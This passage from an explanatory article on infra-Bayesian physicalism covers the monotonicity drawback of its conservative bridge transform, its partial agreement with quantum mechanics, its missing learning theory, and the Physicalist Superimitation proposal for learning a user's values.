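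The revision has a drawback, which Ogren illustrates with a universe that has only one possible physical state, such as a blank wall. Under the conservative transform, an agent with no idea what P outputs will conclude that P is certainly not running. If we narrow its hypothesis by adding that P outputs 1, it will conclude that P is running. So an agent that learns more mathematics can come to allow a possibility it had excluded. This never happens under the liberal transform, because that transform never excludes the possibility that P is running.

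It isn't clear how much this matters. Learning normally narrows what an agent thinks possible, and Kosoy suspected that learning guarantees might require this narrowing. Kosoy also thinks the old principle still contains some truth about learning, since an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one isn't.

### What the theory has not shown

One test of the theory is whether it agrees with quantum mechanics. In the 2022 interview, Kosoy expected it to reproduce all the normal predictions and to imply a single universe without parallel branches, except in strange experiments on the agent itself. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* later worked this out for a simple agent with a memory tape. The theory does not exactly match the textbook probabilities, and more than one copy of the agent can exist, with different memories. A weaker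 agreement holds. The probability that no copy makes a given observation may be close to one if the observation is very unlikely according to quantum mechanics, and is close to zero if it is very likely. The paper describes the framework as "still somewhat tentative" and one ingredient of the bridge transform as not fully principled.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism also lacks a theory of learning. Ogren wrote in April 2025 that this was the "biggest hole" now that monotonicity had been dealt with. Kosoy said in 2022 that there were no proven bounds on an agent's losses, only an idea of what they might look like. The idea was that if an agent could run an experiment that caused almost no loss and revealed which universe it was in, it should do about as well as if it had known from the start. Even this bound would require a trustworthy memory and a computer that works correctly. The theory therefore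 has no guarantee yet for an agent like the robot in the radioactive room, whose hardware the world can corrupt.

Kosoy has also sketched a more limited goal. An agent can't in general learn which physical universe it is in, because the experiment needed to find out might do irreversible damage. But given enough computing power, it could learn mathematics by running programs, as long as running them has no harmful side effects. It would then plan using what it had learned and a fixed prior about physics. A guarantee for such an agent would compare it with a planner that knew the mathematics and had the same prior. If that prior left out the true laws of physics, the agent could meet the guarantee and still be wrong about the world.

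Kosoy and Appel want a prior that favours simple hypotheses, as Solomonoff's does, but in the interview Kosoy said they had not yet defined it. The computing time an agent would need depends on the choice of prior.

The theory also has a practical aim. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes Physicalist Superimitation, a proposed method that relies on physicalism to get an AI to learn a user's values and act on them. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an unfunded proposal to hire a third researcher, Kosoy presents the method as one candidate for making AI safe.

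Recent research has made more progress on the infra-Bayesian half of the theory. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements agents that plan for the worst case in finite settings. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) examines how much computation a learner needs in bandit problems when it doesn't know the credal sets in advance. Both papers study repeated choices with known options, and a learning theory for agents that must locate themselves in a physical world still seems to be missing.
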